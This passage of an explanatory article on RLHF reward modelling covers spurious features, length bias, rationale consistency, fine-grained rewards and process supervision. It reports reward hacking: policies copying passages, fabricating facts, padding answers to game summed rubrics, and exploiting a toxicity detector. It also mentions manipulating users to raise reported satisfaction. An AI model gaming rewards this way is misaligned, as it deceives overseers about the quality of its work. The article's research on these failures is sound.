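|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.167 | 0.610 |
| Bradley–Terry, two tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.167 | 0.673 |
| RFP | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.290 | 0.813 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.987 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.433 | 0.927 |

With the original colours, every model scored at least 0.94 on numerical descriptions and 0.83 on images. An accuracy of 0.167 after the swap is far worse than guessing, so those models had clearly learned to choose by colour. RFP was given the same reasons as ReCouPLe but benefited much less from them. Training must therefore not only supply the reason but also stop other features from explaining the choice. When Hwang and colleagues removed the consistency loss from ReCouPLe, its mean accuracy on the swapped two-task test fell from 0.872 to 0.726.

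The contrast between tasks probably matters too. The sentence "the cube is larger" doesn't show the encoder what a larger cube looks like. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could place red cubes at the high end of the $\psi$ axis and satisfy all three losses. Because the larger cube is blue in the other task, size is the simplest feature that fits both.

More comparisons of the same kind were a poor substitute for reasons. On the swapped picking task, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the two-task Bradley–Terry model from 0.573 to 0.693 and RFP from 0.540 to 0.760, while ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.820 with 500. ReCouPLe-EC also scored 0.783 when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But with four tasks trained together on numerical descriptions, it scored 0.860 on pulling, below the multi-task Bradley–Terry model (0.907) and RFP (0.913).

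These are robotics experiments, and the ambiguity is about a property (size or colour) rather than a span of text, so the reason has no location that anyone could highlight. The preferences and reasons are also synthetic, and in the cube tasks the reason is always true.

### Planted phrases and rewritten answers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ran a text experiment much like the hedging example. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless comparisons. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right about 80 per cent of the time on this data. A standard reward model trained on the unaltered comparisons was right on only 70.6 per cent of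 test pairs, so the phrase predicted the labels better than what that model had learned about the content.

In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2 per cent, while the accuracy of the researchers' model, CausalRM, fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6 per cent.

CausalRM splits the language model's internal representation of an answer into two vectors and computes the reward from only one of them. A separate network learns to predict the preference from the other vector, while the encoder learns to remove whatever helps that prediction. A penalty also limits how much information the reward vector can carry. But this design does not identify the cause of a preference. The planted phrase predicts the label, so by these criteria it could belong in the reward vector. Much of the protection may come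 from the information limit, because a baseline with the limit but not the split lost only 4.0 points.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which changes the training data instead. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. It might correct only the half-moon sentence in the tides answer. The corrected version is labeled "better", and since both versions contain the same advice to walkers, that advice can't explain the label.

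Rewriting can change other things by accident, such as length. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question, say about baking bread, and labels them a tie because neither answers it. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss is $-\frac{1}{2}[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, which is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. On these pairs, the loss penalizes a model that scores the longer answer higher regardless of the question.

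With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard test, from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent. RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method, reached 83.5 and beat Crome on difficult chat questions (69.2 against 65.8). A version of Crome that compares both answers directly had larger gains. It also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. Srivastava and colleagues prove that such rewrites isolate the true causes of quality, but only in an idealised model in which each rewrite changes exactly one attribute.

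Crome uses a language model to select the features that should matter in a response, but this does not recover what the annotator was reacting to. It is a reasonable substitute when the feedback is about factual errors, but a weaker one when it is about taste.

### Length and style

Length is the best-known feature that reward models have overvalued. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on the Helpful-Harmless data and found that score correlated strongly with length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer outputs accounted for most of the improvement in reward during training. Even a reward based only on length reproduced most of the quality gains over the starting model. They traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned a length bias from preference data.

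*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, whereas earlier corrections assumed a straight line or left the shape unspecified. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reduces the bias toward longer responses by adding a causal regularisation term to reward-model training, and strengthening that term moves shorter responses up the ranking. Yang and colleagues found the opposite bias on mathematics problems, where the baseline reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. This fits the hedging example, in which the direction of the bias depends on what happens to accompany good answers in the data.

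In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated such biases from human preferences. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping other features as constant as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models. On average, the presence of these features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

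The average combines different results for lists and jargon. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. In the controlled pairs, people liked lists even more than the training data suggested, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15 per cent of pairs. People were less keen on jargon when it was the main difference between two answers, and here the models' choices differed from theirs more than half the time. Annotators therefore do prefer lists, whereas jargon, like the hedge, accompanied better or worse answers without being the reason for the choice.

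If people prefer lists or longer text, a reward model that gives these features high scores has learned the preference correctly. Developers may still dislike the result, but identifying the referent more precisely would only confirm the preference. Annotator error is also separate from referent ambiguity, because marking the exact sentence doesn't help if the annotator wrongly believes it. LLM judges can also favour style over a small local correction, and in the same study they were biased towards flattery, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, whereas people chose it about half the time.

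### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A score alone doesn't show which features a reward model used. Generative reward models write out their reasons before they choose, so researchers can compare those reasons with human ones. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took expert comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset and used GPT-5 to split the experts' written explanations into separate points. They asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list their reasons. Another model matched each model's reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The score, called rationale consistency, is the share of the experts' points that have a match in that model's list.

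One prompt asked for advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two sets because the first left out the app's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set. o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name, and it gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead credited the second set's emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It didn't check their length, so it would presumably have accepted the same heading above advertisements that were too long.

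On the full test, the two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best models scored only around 0.4.

When Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model with GRPO and rewarded it only for making the experts' choice, its reasons got worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. When they multiplied the reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. They use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a model gives the right label for the wrong reason, though the term usually refers to a model hiding its aims.

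Even a model with good judgment may score low if it finds valid points that the experts left out. A model's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice, so better reasons do not guarantee a better basis for the choice. But the models trained on reasons also chose more accurately on other benchmarks. The larger one averaged 84.6 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for the same model trained on choices alone.

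### More varied data or better reasons

One reply is that preference data can identify the cause even when users give no reasons, if the data are varied enough. In the hedging example, developers could add the hedge to a random half of the answers and delete it from the rest. Users would then dislike 30 per cent of both groups, and even a reward model that couldn't recognise false claims would learn that the hedge didn't cause the dislike. New ratings would also help. Once the policy stopped hedging, users would still dislike 30 per cent of its answers, which would show that the predicted 10 per cent was wrong. Tien and colleagues recommend both wider coverage and repeated queries during training. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, reward models improved as the overlap between features grew.

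Sometimes the additional data don't need labels. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models to find the odd one out among five foods. When the other four were always fruit, an ordinary reward model learned "not fruit" and often did no better than chance on other categories. Adding unlabelled examples from a new category, and training the model to represent old and new examples alike, largely solved the problem. They warn that the model could still find a shortcut, such as treating vegetables as fruit, and suggest using more diverse examples to guard against this.

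It is hard to know which features to vary. Someone has to suspect the hedge before they can randomise it, and a long answer has many other features that might accompany an error. Targeted corrections can also go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs that penalised each of their five features, which reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. But disagreement over flattery and lists rose, because the original models had not overvalued them.

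A stated reason removes the need to search for the feature behind the feedback. A user who writes "the claim about half moon is false" has ruled out the hedge without thinking about it. But people may invent reasons after the fact. When Wu secretly switched the response that annotators had chosen, about a fifth of their justifications described the one they had rejected. A false reason could be worse than none in a method like ReCouPLe, because the method would tie the reward to the wrong feature and suppress the right one. Hwang and colleagues tested 16 paraphrases of their reason and found no loss of accuracy with ReCouPLe-EC, but the paraphrases changed only the reason's wording, not whether it was true. They acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

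Training on the experts' explanations improved benchmark results, which suggests that human reasons carry useful information even if some are rationalisations. But those experts cited specific evidence, and many everyday reasons are vaguer. For example, "One of these claims is wrong" would rule out the hedge as the problem, but the reward model would still have to identify which claim was wrong.

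## Marking errors sentence by sentence in long answers

An annotator can highlight the fourth sentence of the tides answer to mark the false claim for the reward model. Wu and colleagues developed one of the first training methods to use such highlights, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They compared it with training on whole-response preferences from the same annotators. Their policy models, GPT-2 and T5, are tiny by today's standards, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design still matters because many later methods also reward parts or properties of an answer separately and add up the rewards.

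### What the annotators marked

The main experiment used ambiguous factual questions, such as when the French joined the American Revolution, together with Wikipedia passages that contained relevant information. After fine-tuning on 1,000 human-written answers, T5 answered the remaining questions. Fifteen crowd workers then marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
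- claims that the passages contradicted or did not support
- missing information, which they recorded for the answer as a whole

The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has error marks for about 3,350 answers. Workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, so a claim that was both false and off-topic counted only as irrelevant. This partly explains why 76 per cent of the marked spans were marked as irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers also lacked some information.

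Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether a clause (text between commas or semicolons) contained irrelevant text, 92 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85 per cent of the time on whether an answer was complete. Given how common these errors were, they would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time on clauses and 62 per cent of the time on completeness by guessing. Wu and colleagues therefore used clauses, sentences and whole answers as their units.

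This choice discards part of what the workers marked. If someone highlights only the word "half" in the tides answer, the whole fourth sentence gets the label. But exact boundaries would be unreliable, since another person might highlight "half moon" or everything before the comma. Annotators also disagree on other detailed labels. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) reports that their agreement on specific errors in summaries was below 0.5 in existing datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same paper, a fact checker trained on labels from a language model did better than one trained on human labels.

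Workers took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer and correct it, and about the same time to compare four answers in all six possible pairs.

### Three reward models and one sum

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance and factuality models read the whole answer, with a marker in front of each segment, and predict at each marker whether the next segment contains an error. A segment earns +1 if the model finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and learns from pairs, like an ordinary reward model. The reward at token $t$ is

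$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

$L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each score applies at the end of its segment. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

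Suppose the relevance model objects only to the advice to walkers in the tides answer, and the factuality model only to the half-moon sentence. The sentences then earn the following rewards, before the completeness score and the penalty:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall of the sea | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Gravity of the Moon and Sun | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
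| Fifty minutes later each day | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Largest tides at half moon | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Tide tables and walkers | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The false sentence still earns 0.1, because both of its clauses are relevant. A corrected version would earn 1.1, so training favours the correction. But if the completeness score stayed the same, an answer without the sentence would earn slightly less than one with the error.

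PPO's advantage at a token counts only rewards from that token onward, so the −0.5 penalty at the end of the fourth sentence can't affect the fifth, however poor the value model is. Some of the penalty can still reach the correct sentences before the error.

All of this depends on the reward models, which made many mistakes. The relevance model classified 69.6 per cent of clauses correctly and had most trouble with background information. The factuality model was right about 77.8 per cent of sentences, but about 68 per cent of the sentences in its training data had no error, so a model that never found one would have done nearly as well. The factuality model did catch more than 80 per cent of the errors in which T5 had invented a direct answer to the question.

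### A toxicity reward after every sentence

An experiment with only one kind of fault gives a cleaner test of location. GPT-2 continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector trained on human ratings, supplied the reward. Let $P_j$ be the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences of a continuation, from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward of $1 - P_n$ after all $n$ sentences. The other received $P_{j-1} - P_j$ after each sentence, which is negative if the sentence makes the text more toxic. These smaller rewards add up to

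$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (P_{j-1} - P_j) = P_0 - P_n,$$

which differs from $1 - P_n$ only by a constant. Both schemes therefore rank complete texts identically, and they differ only in when the policy receives the reward.

For each prompt, Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 with one reward per sentence. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a larger GPT-2 model, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

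The two runs also differed in their training settings. A search chose a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model ($\beta = 0.1$ instead of 0.3) and a smaller $\lambda$ (0.95 instead of 0.99) for the run with sentence rewards. In Wu and colleagues' experience, a weaker penalty lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. The weaker penalty could therefore explain part of the drop in toxicity, but not why the text was also more fluent than under the single reward.

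The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, or about two sentences, so this experiment provides little evidence about long answers. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit Perspective's mistakes would have scored well.

### Results in question answering

For question answering, Wu and colleagues trained one T5 policy on the three rewards and another on whole-response preferences. The table shows how the three reward models scored the test answers. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments without a detected error, and the completeness column gives an average score.

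| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Whole-response preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Training on preferences made the answers more factual but less relevant. Fine-grained training improved factuality further, and its relevance reward kept relevance from falling but did not raise it. The reward models that scored the answers in this table were also used to train the fine-grained policy, which gives it an advantage, but human annotators found the same pattern in 200 test answers.

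The annotators also compared the two trained policies directly. They judged the fine-grained answer more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. For overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5 per cent of cases (61) and the other in 24.5 per cent (49), with 45 per cent ties. If the cases are independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Still, it is notable that the fine-grained policy performed comparably, because the other policy had been trained on this kind of overall judgment.

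Wu and colleagues also found that the preference model predicted 57.2 per cent of held-out human choices, while the completeness model was right on 70.9 per cent of its pairs. They took this as evidence that overall judgments are more ambiguous than judgments of a specific fault. But people chose the better answer in the preference pairs, whereas an algorithm built the completeness pairs by comparing the passage sentences an answer drew on with those behind a worker's corrected answer. A fixed rule probably produces more predictable labels than people do, whatever they are judging. The agreement between workers is better evidence for Wu and colleagues' view.

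A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained reward models of varying accuracy for relevance, factuality and completeness on QA-Feedback, and the more accurate ones did not produce better language models.

### What changed besides location

The question-answering comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from locating errors. The fine-grained policy received separate scores for different kinds of error as well as different places in the answer, and its developers set the weights by hand. The completeness model also learned from corrected answers, which preferences do not provide. As in the toxicity experiment, the two runs used different values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

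Wu and colleagues could have done one more run with the same three reward models and weights, but with all the scores delivered together at the last token. Comparing that policy with the fine-grained one would have measured the effect of location alone.

The weights certainly had a large effect. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the fine-grained policy that differed only in the weight on relevance:

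| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Changing this weight by 0.1 moved the factuality score by about 0.05, more than the 0.035 gained by replacing whole-response preferences with fine-grained rewards. Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to suit different users, since some want short answers and others want background. This is an advantage, but a developer must then decide how much irrelevance to accept for each correct fact. With whole-response preferences, annotators make that decision implicitly each time they choose between responses.

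### Rewards that compete

The three rewards pulled the policy in different directions during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, completeness fell and then recovered, and factuality rose throughout. Removing one reward model at a time made the conflict clearer. These scores come from the development set:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
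|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, because a copied sentence is almost always supported by them and so receives +0.5 even if it has little to do with the question. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly without using the passages and made up facts.

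Current training often uses many more criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own checklist and describes two ways to turn it into a reward. In the first, an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. In the second, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared these methods by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. It measured coverage of the checklist and appropriateness, which a judge scored using physicians' criteria kept out of training. Training on the sum of separate criterion scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Training on one overall score based on the same checklist raised coverage to 34.9 and cut appropriateness only to 36.7. The sum let the policy make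 up for a missed decision with easier points. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Limiting the length made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed appropriateness.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging one criterion at a time rather than overall quality. In its notation, the difference in overall quality between two answers is $\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$, where $\Delta_m$ is the difference on criterion $m$, $\alpha_m$ is its weight and $Z_m$ is the contribution of everything else. If the tides answer is less accurate than the other answer but much clearer, $Z_m$ can cancel or reverse the effect of the error. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, accuracy has a weight of only $1/K$. Asking the judge about accuracy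 alone removes $Z_m$.

The two results are compatible. Separate judgments make it clearer what the feedback is about, but someone still has to decide how to combine them, and simply adding them up can work badly. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria so that several had to be met together also raised appropriateness, to 34.9, even though their wording stayed the same.

### Finer feedback on images

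Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected finer feedback to improve reward models for image generators, especially when data were scarce. They used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for overall satisfaction. The finer feedback was up to 12 scores per image for properties such as distortion, brightness and how well the objects matched the prompt. They compared reward models that learned the overall ratings directly with models that learned to predict the separate scores and then combined them to estimate the overall rating.

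The model trained directly on overall ratings predicted held-out ratings better than the finer model did. The difference nearly vanished when people compared images that the two kinds of model had selected. They preferred the overall model's choice in 25.6 per cent of cases and the finer model's in 24.9 per cent, and were unsure in 49.5 per cent.

AI models had supplied the separate scores, which may not match what people would have said. The scores may also have covered the wrong properties. To test this explanation, Collins and colleagues created an artificial rater that judged images only by whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Finer feedback on these three properties produced a better reward model than the rater's overall verdicts did. Adding irrelevant properties made little difference, but performance fell sharply when the feedback covered only properties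 the rater ignored.

A form with fixed categories captures the referent only if the categories include it. Someone who dislikes the tides answer for its lecturing tone has no suitable category in QA-Feedback and might mark the last sentence as irrelevant instead.

Finer feedback also took longer in a study of images. People comparing images needed 53 seconds on average to give an overall preference and a total of 186 seconds to judge eight properties one by one. They didn't mark places in the images, so the study tests the value of naming a property, not of locating a fault.

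### Testing location on its own

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, tested the effect of marking where errors occur. They trained a small translation model (602 million parameters) on about 59,000 machine translations in which professional translators had highlighted the errors. Their method lowers the probability of each highlighted span, raises the probability of the text before the first error, and ignores unmarked text after the first error. In a control run, any error counted against the whole translation.

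On an automatic measure of errors, where lower is better, the located marks scored 2.88 from English to German and the control scored 3.16. From Chinese to English the scores were 3.97 and 3.99, so location made almost no difference. Much of the gain in German came from ignoring the text after the first error. In a version trained only on machine translations, lowering the probability of the marked spans improved the score from 3.49 to 3.33. Ignoring the text after the first error then improved it to 2.94, and this larger gain requires knowing only where the first error begins.

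Fine-Grained RLHF needs marks on every new answer the model writes during training, and people can't supply them fast enough. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes human marks as an early proof of concept that cannot scale to the amount of data used in modern training. Automatic marks are a risky substitute. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro highlight translation errors, its marks overlapped little with human ones, scoring 19 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage.

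Error marks can help even when they are imperfect. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used an automatic translation metric to mark minor, major and critical errors. Rewarding individual tokens produced better translations than giving one reward per sentence, in both automatic and human evaluations. The models included Gemma with 9 billion parameters. The weights mattered here too, and the researchers had to replace the standard penalties for each severity level.

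*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of error location in long factual answers from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. An automatic annotator labelled each sentence true or false, and the answer in each pair with the higher share of true sentences became the preferred one. Unlike ordinary DPO, Mask-DPO then trains only on the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false ones in the rejected answer. If the tides answer were the rejected one, the update would lower the probability of only its half-moon sentence.

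This change raised the share of true sentences from 68.4 to 77.5 per cent, according to the annotator that had labelled the training data. FactScore, a separate measure that checks individual facts, rose much less, from 23.4 to 25.6 per cent. Part of the larger gain probably came from the policy learning that annotator's standards. The smaller gain still came from locating the errors, since the pairs and their labels did not change.

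Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which reproduced five earlier methods. One of these, FactAlign, trains on labels for whole answers and individual sentences. Its published version had gained 24.8 points on a factuality score. In the new tests, the model that FactAlign's developers released gained 2.7 points over its starting point, but a model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves lost 2.6. They had left out part of the original training data, and the developers' own version without those data had also failed to improve.

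When they applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B, none improved substantially on the untrained model. Longer training might do better, since they ran each method only once, used smaller training budgets than the original studies, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They found that about two fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant, which standard factuality measures count as successes. QA-Feedback's policy had exploited the same gap when trained without a relevance reward.

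Whether finer rewards are worthwhile can also depend on how much computation they need. In question answering, Fine-Grained RLHF's three small reward models added only about 1 per cent to training time. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), infer sentence rewards without human marks, and such inference can take a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of each step in solutions to mathematics problems by generating several continuations from it. This method scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower when both methods could generate the same number of tokens.

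## Grading each reasoning step instead of the final answer

Mathematics is easier to divide up for grading than prose, because models write their solutions as a series of steps, and each solution ends in an answer that a program can check. Suppose a ferry makes six crossings a day with 40 passengers on each. A quarter of the passengers are children, who pay £2, and the adults pay £5. A model works out the day's takings as follows:

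1. The ferry carries 6 × 40 = 240 passengers a day.
2. A quarter of them, or 60, are children.
3. The other 240 − 60 = 200 are adults.
4. The takings are 200 × £5 + 60 × £2 = £1,120.

Step 3 should give 180 adults, which makes the takings £1,020. A program that checks only the final answer would reject this solution, but it would also reject it if the model had instead miscounted the children in step 2.

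A solution can also reach the right answer despite a faulty step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls and a tenth as many nongendered children. The paper's model wrote several times that there were 3 boys, then multiplied 3 by 30 to get 90 girls and reached the correct total of 123. A grader who checked only the final answer would mark the whole solution correct.

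Solutions with the right final answer are more likely to contain a faulty step when the problem is harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to check solutions by Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5 per cent had a faulty step on grade-school problems from GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on competition problems from MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

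Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores every step, usually by estimating the probability that it is correct.

### One score from several steps

Developers often need a single score for a solution, for example to pick the best of several attempts. They usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. The table applies both rules to the ferry solution (A) and to two other possible solutions, with invented scores.

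| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Both rules rank A last, but the product ranks C first and the minimum ranks B first. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. It therefore falls as steps are added. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.36. The minimum doesn't depend on length in this way, but it uses only the lowest score.

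### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One policy learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because every step is a target. The other started from five worked examples and then learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the correct final answer.

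At test time, each policy again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. For each method, annotators then checked 200 selected solutions that had the right final answer. The trace error is the share of these solutions in which annotators found at least one faulty step.

| Policy learned from | Solution selected by | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
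|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two policies got similar numbers of final answers right, although one was trained on a few tokens of supervision per problem and the other on hundreds. The policy trained on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. These trace error rates are rough, however, because they depend on how many raters must object to a solution. The 19.8 per cent figure is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9 per cent if two had to object and 31.7 per cent if one were enough.

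To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model did almost as well without these labels. Its scores matched the annotators' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on just 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. Given enough solutions, a model can therefore learn a good deal about individual steps from outcome labels, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. The researchers expect a weaker effect in areas where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

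*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used the harder MATH problems and far more human feedback, collected in PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels. Selecting from up to 1,860 solutions per test problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer on 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote.

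The process and outcome reward models had learned from different solutions. Annotators had mainly labelled convincing solutions with wrong answers for the process reward model, while the outcome reward model learned from a random sample about ten times as large. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of annotators to label a single set of solutions in two ways, step by step and as right or wrong overall. They produced a third set of labels by checking the final answers of the same solutions. Smaller reward models trained on the step labels were better at choosing correct solutions than the others at every amount of data. Those trained on the overall labels did better than those trained on final-answer checks, which count a solution as right even if it reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

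Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment, since an outcome reward model must infer where a wrong solution failed. They also found that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which may explain the near-tie on GSM8K. Both datasets are now easy for leading models. The main experiment tested only how well reward models select among finished solutions, which is less demanding than training a policy against them.

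### Why labelling stopped at the first error

Step 4 of the ferry solution multiplies and adds correctly, but it starts from the wrong number of adults. One careful annotator could call it correct because the arithmetic is sound, and another could call it wrong because the takings are not £1,120. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect.

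Stopping at the first error also simplified the comparison between outcome and process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. If a solution is correct, both kinds of supervision indicate that every step is correct. If it is wrong, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake. Annotators with no answer to check against can mark that location with little extra effort, because they must find a mistake before they can reject the solution.

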